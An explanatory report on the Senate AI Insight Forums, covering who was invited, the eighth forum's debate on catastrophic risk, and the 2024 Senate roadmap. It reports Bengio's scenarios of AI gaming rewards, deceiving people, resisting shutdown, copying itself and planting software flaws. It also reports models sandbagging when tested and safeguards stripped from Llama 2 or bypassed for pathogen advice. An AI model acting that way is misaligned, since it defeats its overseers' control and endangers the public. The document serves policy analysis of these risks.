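Schumer promised that the series would be "above all, balanced", and in the opening remarks that Senate Democrats published, he called balance one of the forums' watchwords, alongside bipartisanship. He meant that developers would attend along with sceptics from outside the industry, such as labour and civil rights leaders, and sceptics from inside it who had the technical experience to suggest changes.

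His critics mostly counted how many seats went to large companies instead. Bloomberg Government described the first list as mainly industry officials with "a sliver" of civil society groups. That is a little unfair, since unions and nonprofits had eight of the 22 main seats. According to Miller, public figures from high-profile technology companies made up around 60% of the first forum. The main guests included 11 people from such companies, or 12 (55%) with Schmidt. By either percentage, more than half the guests had made their careers at the companies that Congress was thinking of regulating.

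The industry replied that its members disagree with one another. A lobbyist for the Information Technology Industry Council told Bloomberg Government that "AI isn't a monolith" and that the roster showed it. He was right that Musk and Zuckerberg differ sharply on how dangerous AI is. But executives who disagree about the technology may still agree about how much their companies should have to pay or disclose, and they can't supply the experience of the people it affects. Maya Wiley, the head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, made a related point before she attended, saying that the industry couldn't set the safeguards without people "on the receiving end" of the technology.

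Fight for the Future wanted more human rights groups representing Black, brown, disabled and queer people at the forums, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). More than 70 artists who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) asked Schumer for a place in the discussion, in a letter organised by Creative Commons, a nonprofit that promotes the sharing of creative work. After the second forum, the filmmaker Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of the 43 guests so far, Writers Guild president Meredith Stiehm, had been an artist.

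The hosts partly met the artists' request at the seventh forum, which included Rick Beato, a musician and YouTuber, and the unions for actors and for stage and film crews. But most of the other seats from the creative industries went to employers and trade associations, such as Sony Music and the Motion Picture Association. Their interests overlap with artists' but sometimes conflict. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, supported a draft bill there to protect performers from unauthorised digital copies, while the Motion Picture Association wanted changes before it would support the bill. The letter had asked for artists who work with generative AI, but neither list identifies anyone as one.

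The angriest objection was to a guest at the fourth forum, Hoan Ton-That, whose company, Clearview AI, had collected photographs of people's faces without their consent to train its facial recognition software. Fight for the Future (2023) called the invitation astounding and noted that the company had faced bans and lawsuits in several countries. The group's director, Evan Greer, compared it to inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety. The group also claimed that the hosts had initially excluded civil rights groups. That is wrong as a general statement, because Wiley and UnidosUS president Janet Murguía were on the list for the first forum, though the hosts may well have left out others who asked to come.

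In his written statement, *AI Insight Forum*, Ton-That (2023) defended Clearview's facial recognition tool as one that police and government agencies use to investigate crimes such as child exploitation and murder after the event, not in real time. There was a case for inviting him, since facial recognition was a large part of that day's discussion and senators could hear its best-known seller answer its opponents. But the invitation also lent the company some respectability, and the hosts didn't make the case for it themselves. Schumer did not respond to the Washington Examiner's questions about it. Less than three weeks later, Senator Ed Markey (2023), a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Ton-That that Clearview's technology posed a serious threat to privacy and civil liberties. He mentioned the company's part in Congress's work on AI and urged it to consider the privacy concerns if it was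 serious about taking part.

Miller judged the ninth forum perhaps the least balanced of the series, though sector counts alone don't make this clear. Companies and trade associations had ten of the 21 seats, a smaller share than at the first forum, and nonprofits had seven. But five of those seven went to people from security institutes, which tend to favour faster military adoption of AI. Miller counted only the American Civil Liberties Union, the Brennan Center and one union as a counterweight. A listed affiliation can also conceal an interest. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Michèle Flournoy under the Center for a New American Security, the think tank she co-founded, while Miller's entry for her begins with WestExec Advisors, the consulting firm where she was managing partner.

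Taken together, the later lists were broader than the first. Companies and investors held about half the seats at the first forum and 36% across the other eight. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who attended the fourth forum, told Miller that she was unhappy with the balance of the first but glad that later ones "included more diverse voices". She added that the first had perhaps been the most visible.

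Her last point considerably weakens the hosts' defence. The session with the most executives also drew by far the most senators. Jason Oxman, who spoke at the fourth forum for the Information Technology Industry Council, estimated that about ten senators besides the hosts came at some point. Most of the audience there was staff, because the senators had to leave to vote on a spending package.

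## What was said about catastrophic risk at the eighth forum?

The eighth forum, titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", took place on the morning of 6 December 2023. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Several of the 17 participants thought nobody knew how to do this for very capable systems.

The hosts published no transcript, so the only evidence of the conversation itself is what those present later recalled. Senator Schumer's prepared remarks are public, and his office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists written statements by every participant except Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants submitted these statements, of up to five pages each, before the event (Bourgon 2023, *Written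 statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*).

### A round of probabilities

In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that he and Young would lead an hour on long-term risks that morning, then Rounds and Heinrich would lead an hour on solutions. He wanted to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms". He expected the questions to include whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download, how advanced systems would behave towards each other with little supervision, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed work on AGI. He also asked his guests to stop comparing AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons. In their written statements, they had already compared it to electric motors, uranium, new drugs and particle accelerators.

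He then asked each participant to give a p(doom) for AGI and a "p(hope)" in 30 seconds or less, Miller reports. The question isn't in his prepared text, but he confirmed to Axios that the topic came up. He declined to give his own number. One participant, who asked not to be named, told Axios that the answers varied widely or that people declined to give one.

Three participants later described their answers to Miller. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a figure in the double digits. He didn't think it useful to be more exact, because odds of 50%, 25% and about 17% (a coin flip, two heads in a row and Russian roulette) were all unacceptable. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said her range was about the same as for other hypothetical, unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle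 accelerator. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the question. He called doom a decision problem because people can change the outcome, which they can't do with the weather. This is a fair objection to asking senators to take a forecast as given, since their own choices affect it.

Russell also recalled that a number of people had said zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. He was a little surprised that senators had invited them. Nobody has published a list of the answers, so outsiders can't check this. Companies and investors held seven of the 17 seats. At least two of the seven, Kaplan of Anthropic and Mądry of OpenAI, had taken catastrophic risk seriously in writing (Kaplan, 2023, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*; Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*), so they are unlikely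 to have said zero. Russell may well be right about the people who did, but that doesn't show that money decided their answers, because someone who thinks AI is safe is also more likely to invest in it.

Schumer's questions centred on whether AGI was achievable and whether it should be the biggest worry, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Senators Convene AI Forums* (2023). Okezue Bell, president of the nonprofit Fidutam, told Miller that the second question was among the most contentious topics. Although the written statements of the most worried participants were not calm, Schumer said afterwards that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. He also told reporters that the panel took a calmer approach than many experts had, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

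### How people might lose control

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, gave the most detailed account of how an AI system might come to act against people. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) starts with the simplest case, in which somebody deliberately tells a powerful system to preserve itself above all else. Well-meaning developers could also fail. They cannot state human moral judgements formally, so they train a model by rewarding behaviour they like and penalising behaviour they don't, and they cannot verify which goals it acquires. A capable enough system might adopt the reward itself as its goal and take control from its operators so that it keeps receiving the reward.

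Such a system would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Bengio thought it might deceive people, copy itself to computers around the world, or plant security flaws in the software it helps to write. He also described how people could gradually lose oversight of most important decisions without any AI rebelling. Organisations could hand over more and more decisions because AI is quicker and cheaper, and because their competitors are doing the same.

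Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, called the most obvious failure the King Midas problem, where a machine pursues exactly the objective people gave it, but that objective is wrong. For example, social media companies set their recommendation systems to maximise clicks, and the systems learned to manipulate users. He considered language models worse in this respect, because developers train them to imitate people and don't know what goals the models pick up. He also dismissed the film plot in which a machine becomes conscious and turns on its makers, noting that a chess program can beat a human player by being more competent, without being conscious.

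Bourgon made the strongest claim, writing that if developers build smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the most likely outcome is human extinction. He argued that once people automate a task such as chess, AI soon becomes better at it than any human, and he expected the same for science, persuasion and gaining power. He added that humans have wiped out many species without hostility, because human goals conflicted with those species' interests. He accepted that the AI of 2023 was not an existential threat.

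His argument supports the claim that people could lose control of AI much better than it supports what he presented as his institute's assessment, that they would probably all die. Bengio was more careful, calling catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one" and conceding that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory.

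The speakers from the two AI companies gave milder warnings. Kaplan saw no imminent danger but expected fast progress. He and colleagues had found that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. He said the computation used to train the largest models was growing tenfold a year and had plenty of room to grow, since training one still cost far less than the Hubble telescope. He worried that it would be hard to build a steerable system that was nearly as intelligent and aware of its surroundings as its designers. Mądry listed the dangers his team at OpenAI was starting to track: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models acting autonomously. The team was also looking for dangers that nobody had yet thought of.

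### Who would have to prove what

Bengio and Russell both wanted to put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do with new medicines. Russell asked for proof of safety before release, while Bengio wanted developers of potentially catastrophic systems to demonstrate safety before full training as well as before deployment. The earlier deadline matters if a system could copy itself elsewhere, as Bengio feared, because it might do so before any release.

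Russell admitted that "safe" was too vague a requirement, so he proposed minimum "red lines". A developer would have to prove that its system would not replicate itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information, or defame real people. If a system crossed one of these lines, the authorities would terminate it and remove it from the market. Downloadable models would need built-in code that let a regulator shut down every copy.

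Russell said that nobody understood how language models worked internally and that it was trivially easy to remove the safeguards from open-source ones. Developers therefore probably could not have proved that a chatbot would never defame anyone. If strictly applied, his rule would probably have taken existing chatbots off the market until research made such proof possible. He considered the pressure to do that research a benefit, but companies would have seen the rule as a ban.

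Bengio proposed a broader set of controls. Because regulators often can't tell how dangerous a system will be before it exists, he suggested using the amount of computation used in training as a rough guide, with a threshold that changes as the technology does. Developers would have to register models above the threshold. A regulator, instead of a company's chief executive, would decide whether to allow the open release of a powerful model, and could trigger a one-way off-switch. He claimed only that the switch would help against developers who were unscrupulous or making too much money to stop. That limited claim is sensible, because the switch might do little about a system that had already copied itself.

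Bourgon asked for a federal office to license the most advanced AI development. Until it existed, companies would test their models for dangerous abilities and report to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had recently announced. If the results revealed a national security emergency, the institute could stop development. He also wanted a registry of advanced chips, recording their location, owner and purpose, because large numbers of chips are the only ingredient of advanced AI that is hard to obtain. The registry would help enforce an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

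Neither Kaplan nor Mądry asked for a specific law. Kaplan described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, which set safety levels loosely modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models would need stronger precautions, and the company would have to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put the required precautions in place. He presented the policy as a prototype for later regulation. Mądry described a similar framework that OpenAI was still writing, in which test results would trigger changes to security, development and deployment.

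In both cases the company would write the rules and judge its own compliance. Bourgon mentioned Anthropic's policy by name and argued that voluntary promises wouldn't hold when there was so much money to make from more capable models. Anthropic has since loosened the policy to compete with other AI companies, according to the AI Now Institute, and this makes Bourgon's prediction look better. The institute's co-director, Sarah Myers West, described the original policy as a promise to stop building systems that the company couldn't control.

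### The sceptics' case

Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, could see no plausible path from AI to human extinction. He complained that most arguments for one amounted to "it could happen", and that he could no more disprove it than prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to kill us. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, suggested breaking a catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. He illustrated this with an AI takeover within the next 100 years:

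- A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- The other leading systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

Together these figures give a probability of 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. The method has an advantage over a single p(doom) figure, because people have to say which step they doubt. But the second and third figures must be probabilities given that a rogue system already exists. Such a system might be good at deception, and the other systems might share its fault if their developers had trained them in similar ways. Someone who accepted Ng's first figure but put each of the other two at 1 in 2 would get 1 in 4,000. The calculation also leaves out Bengio's slower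 route, in which no system goes rogue.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) that people who predict the end of humanity offer "minimal or no data", and that their warnings could lead to regulation that holds back useful technology and helps China catch up. His main concern was open-source AI. He argued that thousands of outsiders find and fix flaws in open software, so restricting open models would make AI less secure. He also argued that restrictions would shut out academics who can't afford to build their own models.

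Casado's analogy is weaker for AI models than for ordinary software. Outsiders can read a program's code, but a model consists largely of numbers whose meaning nobody fully understands. Casado replied, incorrectly, that the industry had recently "solved" the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions. Kaplan, whose company was working on that problem, called it very difficult and only hoped to audit models this way eventually. As a further reason for caution, Bengio noted that researchers had removed the safeguards from Meta's downloadable Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars.

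Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, compared the fear of "God-like AI" to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. That fear proved unfounded, and she thought halting the research would have been a mistake. Still, she did not conclude that senators should ignore the risk from AI, since they had no way of knowing which experts were right. The comparison is limited because physicists could use well-tested theory to work out what their collisions would do, while she described research on AI safety as "still nascent".

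Most of this disagreement is about what to do while evidence is lacking. Ng and Casado wanted evidence of a specific danger before the government restricted the technology, because restrictions also do harm, including slowing progress against disease and climate change. Russell thought it far better to prepare too early than too late. The sceptics' position would be stronger if the evidence were sure to come in time, but Kaplan wrote that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Kaplan had an interest in making this point, since he also used it to justify Anthropic's decision to build such systems, but it is still plausible.

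That is a good argument for testing and for giving someone the power to halt a system, but a weaker one for Bourgon's international ban, which would do much more harm if he were wrong.

### Does alarm serve the large companies?

Ng and Casado suspected some of the alarm was self-serving. They argued that large companies could use fear of AI to get licensing rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow, which economists call regulatory capture. Ng added that nonprofits use such fears to raise money and individuals use them to get paid speeches, though he accepted that some people were sincere. His accusation resembles Russell's remark about people who said zero, but is aimed at the other side.

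Omaar recalled a conversation at the forum about whether people were raising the alarm sincerely or had other motives. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the regulatory capture theory, though they did not say why.

The written statements give the theory only limited support. The people who asked for licences or proof of safety were two professors and the head of a small nonprofit, not the Anthropic and OpenAI representatives. Kaplan's hope that Anthropic's policy would become a model for regulation fits the theory better, since the company would already be complying. Large companies also had no common position, since IBM and Microsoft had disagreed over licences.

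Rules can still entrench large companies even if their proposers are sincere. Bengio took this seriously. His computation threshold would largely exempt smaller developers, and he wanted several democracies to fund nonprofit AI laboratories so that no single company or government would control the most capable system. Ng also favoured stricter rules for larger companies, but he would have measured size by the number of users, since he thought a model's size was as poor a guide to its danger as a motor's horsepower. A threshold based on users would miss a dangerous model that its developer hadn't yet released, while one based on computation would miss a small model that gave bad medical advice to millions.

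### Biological weapons

Rocco Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, assesses biological risks. Since February 2023 it had been working with AI developers to reduce the risk that language models could help someone use biology to cause harm, according to Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*. Its work included red-teaming (deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of a model), controlled experiments and tests that developers could run repeatedly.

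Russell said an exercise with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how easy it was to get language models to give detailed advice on creating new pathogens, despite their safeguards. Ng replied that a chatbot can tell you to find a good coach and train hard, but winning an Olympic medal remains difficult, and so does the laboratory work needed to make a bioweapon. He said most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies would probably be producing cheap new cures before terrorists could use AI to make weapons.

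The concern has spread since then. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on discussions in which several participants stressed that language models can make biological knowledge accessible to more people, including malicious ones. Later that year, researchers and the heads of several AI companies called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, according to Senator Ossoff's office (*Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence*). These expert judgements don't settle Ng's point about laboratory work, but screening would apply at the stage he considered difficult, where someone has to obtain physical materials.

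### Present harms first

Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, told senators that the best way to address AI's theoretical future risks was to address the harm it was already doing to Americans. She asked for enforceable rules on accountability, transparency, civil rights and data protection, along with the option not to use AI, according to Data & Society (2023). She argued that these would solve current problems and give the country more control over new risks as they arose. Bell similarly told Miller that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into much larger dangers. Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, also took part and submitted a statement, but Miller does not report her views.

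Some of what Haven wanted would help with both kinds of harm. An agency with the staff and legal powers to demand information from a company about a biased hiring tool could also use them on a more dangerous system. Russell's red lines also cover both defamation, an everyday harm, and self-replication. Other measures would help with only one kind. The option not to use AI protects someone from a bad automated decision, but not from a virus that someone else designs with AI. Bengio's proof of safety before training wouldn't help a person who had been wrongly refused a loan by an existing, fairly simple program.

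Ng agreed with Haven that senators should concentrate on actual harms, and he worried that talk of extinction would distract them. Their agreement was limited, though, because Ng wanted to regulate particular products, such as medical devices and lending software, and warned strongly against burdening the technology behind them.

### What they asked for

The table sets out the main requests, five months before the hosts published their choice of ideas in the roadmap.

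| Participant | Danger emphasised | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Loss of control, misuse, concentrated power | Proof of safety before full training and deployment; registration above a computation threshold; an off-switch for the regulator; international agreements, perhaps cutting non-signatories off from AI supplies |
| Russell | Loss of control | Proof before release that systems won't cross red lines; forced termination of those that do; an international coordinating body |
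| Bourgon | Human extinction | A licensing office; mandatory tests, with power to stop development; a chip registry; an international ban on smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe |
| Kaplan | Misuse and autonomous behaviour | No specific law; company safety levels as a prototype for regulation |
| Mądry | Persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons, autonomy | No specific law; OpenAI's own tests and thresholds |
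| Ng | Harmful applications; overregulation | Rules for applications according to risk and reach; transparency from large platforms; money for agencies to estimate risks |
| Casado | Overregulation; losing ground to China | No licensing and no restrictions on open-source AI |
| Omaar | Apocalyptic claims crowding out practical discussion | An institute to define AGI, detect it and plan a response, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence |
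| Haven, for Data & Society | Present harms | Enforceable accountability, transparency, civil rights and data protection; the option not to use AI |

Schumer ended the session with four points that he thought everyone could agree on (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, 2023). He said that AI has great potential and poses both immediate and long-term risks, and that competition among open-source developers could make AI safer if the leading companies took a more open approach. He also said that the government must enforce guardrails against a race to the bottom and should support alignment research.

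The written statements don't show that much agreement. Bengio and Russell both thought that releasing the most capable models openly would make them more dangerous, and Casado didn't argue for any enforceable guardrails. The statements come closer to agreement on research. Ng and Bourgon, who disagreed about as much as any two people on the list, both wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to study AI risks. Ng hoped that the agency would filter out unrealistic fears, while Bourgon expected its research to lay the groundwork for regulation.

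## What did the Senate roadmap recommend, and how did it treat catastrophic risk?

The roadmap that the four hosts published on 15 May 2024 is a non-binding list of suggestions, most of them addressed to Senate committees. The recommendations take up 16 of its 31 pages, and most of the rest lists the forums' participants and summarises the sessions. The AI Working Group described the contents as "areas of consensus" that deserved bipartisan attention in the Congress that ended in January 2025 or a later one. By that standard, the senators could leave out a well-argued proposal simply because it lacked consensus.

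The eight headings match the subjects of the second to ninth forums.

| Policy area | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Innovation | Raise non-defence AI spending to $32 billion a year; fund research, chip programmes, the federal standards agency and a shared pool of computing power for researchers |
| Workforce | Develop laws on training; consider easier immigration for skilled workers |
| High-impact uses | Apply existing consumer and civil rights law to AI; find the gaps in it; act on AI-generated child abuse material |
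| Elections | Label AI-generated election content; protect voters from false material before the November 2024 election |
| Privacy and liability | Pass a comprehensive privacy law; consider who should pay when AI causes harm |
| Transparency and copyright | Consider disclosure rules for AI products and training data; consider protecting people's names, voices and likenesses |
| AI risks | Consider rules based on what AI systems can do; support testing and research |
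| National security | Recruit AI talent for the military; study AGI, export controls and AI-assisted biological weapons |

The innovation section runs to just over four pages and the section on AI risks to less than two.

### How the verbs work

In most of the recommendations, the senators "encourage" someone, usually "the relevant committees", to do something. The only Senate committee they name is Appropriations. How much they are asking for depends on the verb that follows "encourage".

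The Senate roadmap asked committees to "develop legislation aimed at advancing R&D efforts" on AI risks. This request assumed that a law was needed, and a committee would have to draft one to comply. The roadmap also asked committees to "consider legislation to ban the use of AI for social scoring" (rating citizens by their behaviour), which a committee could do by discussing a ban and deciding against it. Another request was to "explore whether there is a need for" a centre where AI companies and the government would share information about risks. A staff memo concluding that there was no need would satisfy that request.

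The Senate roadmap was sometimes much firmer. Its innovation section called for "passing the CREATE AI Act", a bill that had already been introduced and would authorise the shared computing pool.

Miller and colleagues sorted the main recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study. They put AGI, export controls on AI systems and the classification of powerful models under further study. From the risk section, they counted only the request for a research bill as new legislation. Mowshowitz (2024), a newsletter writer who takes the danger of extinction seriously, read the roadmap closely in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*. He described one set of requests as "encouraging another group to consider maybe someone doing something", and thought the same of the entire document.

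### Testing and the capabilities-based regime

The senators began the risk section by encouraging companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". A company could ignore this without penalty. The standards were also unfinished, since the senators then asked committees to support developing standard testing methods.

Mowshowitz questioned whether companies would comply, whether the industry would adopt strict enough standards, and whether a model could do damage before its release. He doubted that the senators were ready for the last question, but Bengio had raised it with them at the eighth forum, when he asked for proof of safety before full training as well as before deployment.

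Participants had suggested that regulation be triggered by the amount of computation used to train a system, its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or how it is used. The senators favored capabilities as the trigger. They asked committees to consider a regime that "focuses on the capabilities of AI systems", protects companies' proprietary information, leaves room for innovation and changes as research on AI capabilities advances.

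The choice matters most for general-purpose models. Under use-based rules, a chatbot would have to meet medical standards when diagnosing patients and lending standards when used for loans at a bank. But nobody would necessarily check whether it could help someone make a pathogen, because no customer lists that as a use. Under a capabilities-based rule, testers would look for that ability, and finding it would create extra duties for the developer regardless of who the customers were. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) supported this approach for the most advanced systems, arguing that use-based rules become hard to apply when schools, hospitals and armies all use the same model.

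A capabilities-based regime depends on the quality of its tests, and Mowshowitz listed 15 ways in which a test could miss something a model can do. For example, the testers might write poor prompts, or someone might later draw out the ability with a little extra training. More worryingly, the model might detect that it was being tested and deliberately underperform. He was content to use tests, but did not trust them to clear a model large enough to advance the state of the art.

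Another difficulty is that nobody can test a model before training it. Bengio had proposed his computation threshold partly for that reason. The senators allowed for a similar measure by asking committees to explore "proxy metrics that may be used in the interim" where tests could not measure capabilities directly.

The Future of Life Institute tried to turn that clause into a rule. It argued that training computation was the best available predictor of a model's capabilities before testing, but that developers could find ways around any single threshold. It therefore suggested several thresholds, and a model that met any one of them would need an independent audit and a licence. Its examples were 10^25 operations in training, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens (roughly, word fragments) of training data, or a particular score on a test of capability or risk. Using several thresholds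 would cover more models than using one, including some that turned out to be harmless.

The recommendation closest to a binding safety rule concerns pre-deployment evaluation. The senators asked committees to develop a framework that "specifies what circumstances would warrant a requirement" for it. A committee would have to write the framework and then a bill to impose the requirement. The senators didn't say whether the developer, an outside body or the government would run the tests, or what would happen to a model that failed. Still, the wording implies that some circumstances would justify mandatory testing, which is more than Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz had conceded in his statement to the eighth forum.

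The senators also asked committees to support red-teaming, auditing standards and rewards for people who report flaws, perhaps through government purchasing. They wanted committees to study the consequences of releasing models openly or keeping them closed.

Some of the most practical safety proposals are in the innovation section. The senators backed funding there for the new AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and for model evaluation tools at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Congress could fund both without settling any argument about regulation.

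### AGI as a national security matter

The senators put AGI under national security, directly before a recommendation on space debris, rather than in the risk section. They acknowledged "the significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about whether general-purpose systems will reach AGI, and noted that it has no widely agreed definition or threshold. They then asked committees to work with experts to define AGI, to assess its likelihood and "the magnitude of the risks", and to develop a policy framework "based on that analysis".

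These are sensible questions, and Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised to find them in the document. But their order is a problem, because a committee that couldn't agree on a definition would have trouble reaching the policy. Attendees said the specialists at the eighth forum put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from zero to double digits, and a Senate committee was unlikely to agree more closely.

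The Future of Life Institute objected that Congress didn't need to define AGI before regulating the most advanced systems, because risk rises with capability along a spectrum and models short of AGI were already behaving unpredictably. This is a good argument, and the senators' own preferred regime supports it. A rule that applies to any model able to carry out a serious cyberattack, for example, works just as well without an agreed definition of AGI.

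In the national security section, the senators also wanted the intelligence agencies to keep monitoring foreign adversaries' progress towards AGI, and encouraged committees to consider legislation to strengthen that work. They made no specific request to track how close American companies were to AGI, though the proposed information-sharing centre might have helped with that.

The hosts also dropped "Doomsday Scenarios" from the eighth forum's title, which became "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" in the roadmap. "Doomsday" still appears in the introduction and in the appendix's summary of the session. Mowshowitz found "existential" and "catastrophic" once each, both in that summary, and did not find "extinction" at all. He also found no reference to people losing control of AI, which had been the main fear of Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon.

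The senators haven't publicly explained the change of title. Mowshowitz guessed that at least one person involved in drafting took these dangers seriously, that others were sceptical, and that they compromised by keeping the proposals and dropping the vocabulary. He admitted he had no experience inferring what such documents leave unsaid. His guess fits the text, but so does the simpler explanation that the senators were mainly worried about hostile governments and terrorists.

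### Biological weapons, exports and secrecy

The senators were more direct about biology, writing that AI "has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons" without attributing the view to anyone. They asked committees to consider the recommendations of two federal commissions, the NSCAI and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, including those on keeping adversaries from obtaining what they would need for an AI-assisted weapons programme. They also supported defence funding to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse, and to develop safeguards against dangerous synthetic materials and pathogens.

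Frazier reports that Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the attention to export controls. But she thought the senators had missed a chance to ask Congress to clarify who is liable when a model has dangerous biological capabilities. In her view, this uncertainty might be holding back innovation, and legal protection for responsible developers could help.

The senators asked committees to make sure the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, kept up with AI. They suggested studying whether manufacturers could build security mechanisms into advanced chips. They also wanted a framework for deciding "when, or if" the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems.

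The senators' most drastic idea was that committees should work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. They modeled this on how the Department of Energy treats Restricted Data, a category of nuclear weapons information that is secret as soon as it exists. Mowshowitz could not remember seeing this proposal before and wondered whether staff at the leading AI companies might one day need security clearances.

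Either measure would also affect open-source AI, because a company can't publish a model for anyone to download while keeping it secret or controlling its export. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was glad that the roadmap didn't attack open-source models. Mowshowitz replied that Thierer must not have thought through the consequences of the national security proposals. Mowshowitz was right about the consequences, but the senators had asked only for frameworks, which might never lead to restrictions.

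### What became of the eighth forum's requests

The table compares the main remedies participants requested in December 2023 with the closest passages in the roadmap. "Adopted" means only that the senators recommended something similar.

| Request | Closest passage in the roadmap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before release (Russell, Bengio) | A framework for when to require pre-deployment evaluation | Softened |
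| Proof of safety before full training (Bengio) | None | Dropped |
| Registration of models above a computation threshold (Bengio) | Proxy metrics where tests fall short | Softened |
| A licensing office (Bourgon) | None | Dropped |
| Official power to halt or switch off a system (Russell, Bengio, Bourgon) | None | Dropped |
| A registry of advanced chips (Bourgon) | A study of security mechanisms on chips | Softened |
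| An international ban on smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe (Bourgon) | None | Dropped |
| An international coordinating body (Russell) | Agreements and research institutes with allies | Softened |
| Company safety levels as a prototype for regulation (Kaplan) | Industry standards and a capabilities-based regime | Largely adopted |
| Money for NIST to study AI risks (Ng, Bourgon) | Funding for NIST, including its AI Safety Institute | Adopted |
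| Rules for particular applications (Ng) | Case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses | Partly adopted |
| No restrictions on open-source AI (Casado) | A study of release choices; possible export controls and classification | Left open |
| An institute to define and detect AGI (Omaar (2023)) | Committees to define AGI and estimate its likelihood | Softened |
| Enforceable rules on present harms (Haven) | Support for a privacy law; a search for gaps in existing law | Softened |

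The senators kept the proposals for research, testing and spending but dropped every request that would have let an official stop a company from building or releasing a model. Their position on AGI was closest to that of Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, one of the session's sceptics, who had also wanted someone to define AGI before deciding how to respond.

The consensus standard partly explains this. Companies had disagreed over licences, and Bourgon's ban would have divided almost any group. But the senators were willing to settle some disputes. Participants had also disagreed about what should trigger regulation, and the senators still chose capabilities as the trigger.

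The roadmap also left out some points on which Schumer had claimed agreement when he closed the eighth forum. It didn't call for enforcing guardrails against a race to the bottom, and it backed research on AI risks in general without mentioning alignment research by name.

The appendix does little to help committees find the missing ideas. In their summary of the eighth forum, the senators reported that participants "varied substantially in their level of concern" and mostly wanted more research and collaboration. The senators didn't mention licences, chip registries or off-switches, so a committee aide would have to follow the links to the written statements to learn that anyone had proposed them.

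Two days after the roadmap came out, Bourgon's institute, MIRI (2024), sent Senator Mitt Romney's office a letter commenting on a rival framework for extreme AI risks.

### Relief, and an argument over what was missing

Companies were the most positive. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) quotes IBM's Arvind Krishna, who promised to "help bring this roadmap to life". Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, liked that the roadmap avoided "AI scaremongering" and did not call for a single federal AI agency. Omaar saw evidence that Congress was listening to people who wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI. She hoped committees would often choose guidelines and incentives over new regulations, and asked for a national plan to widen the use of AI.

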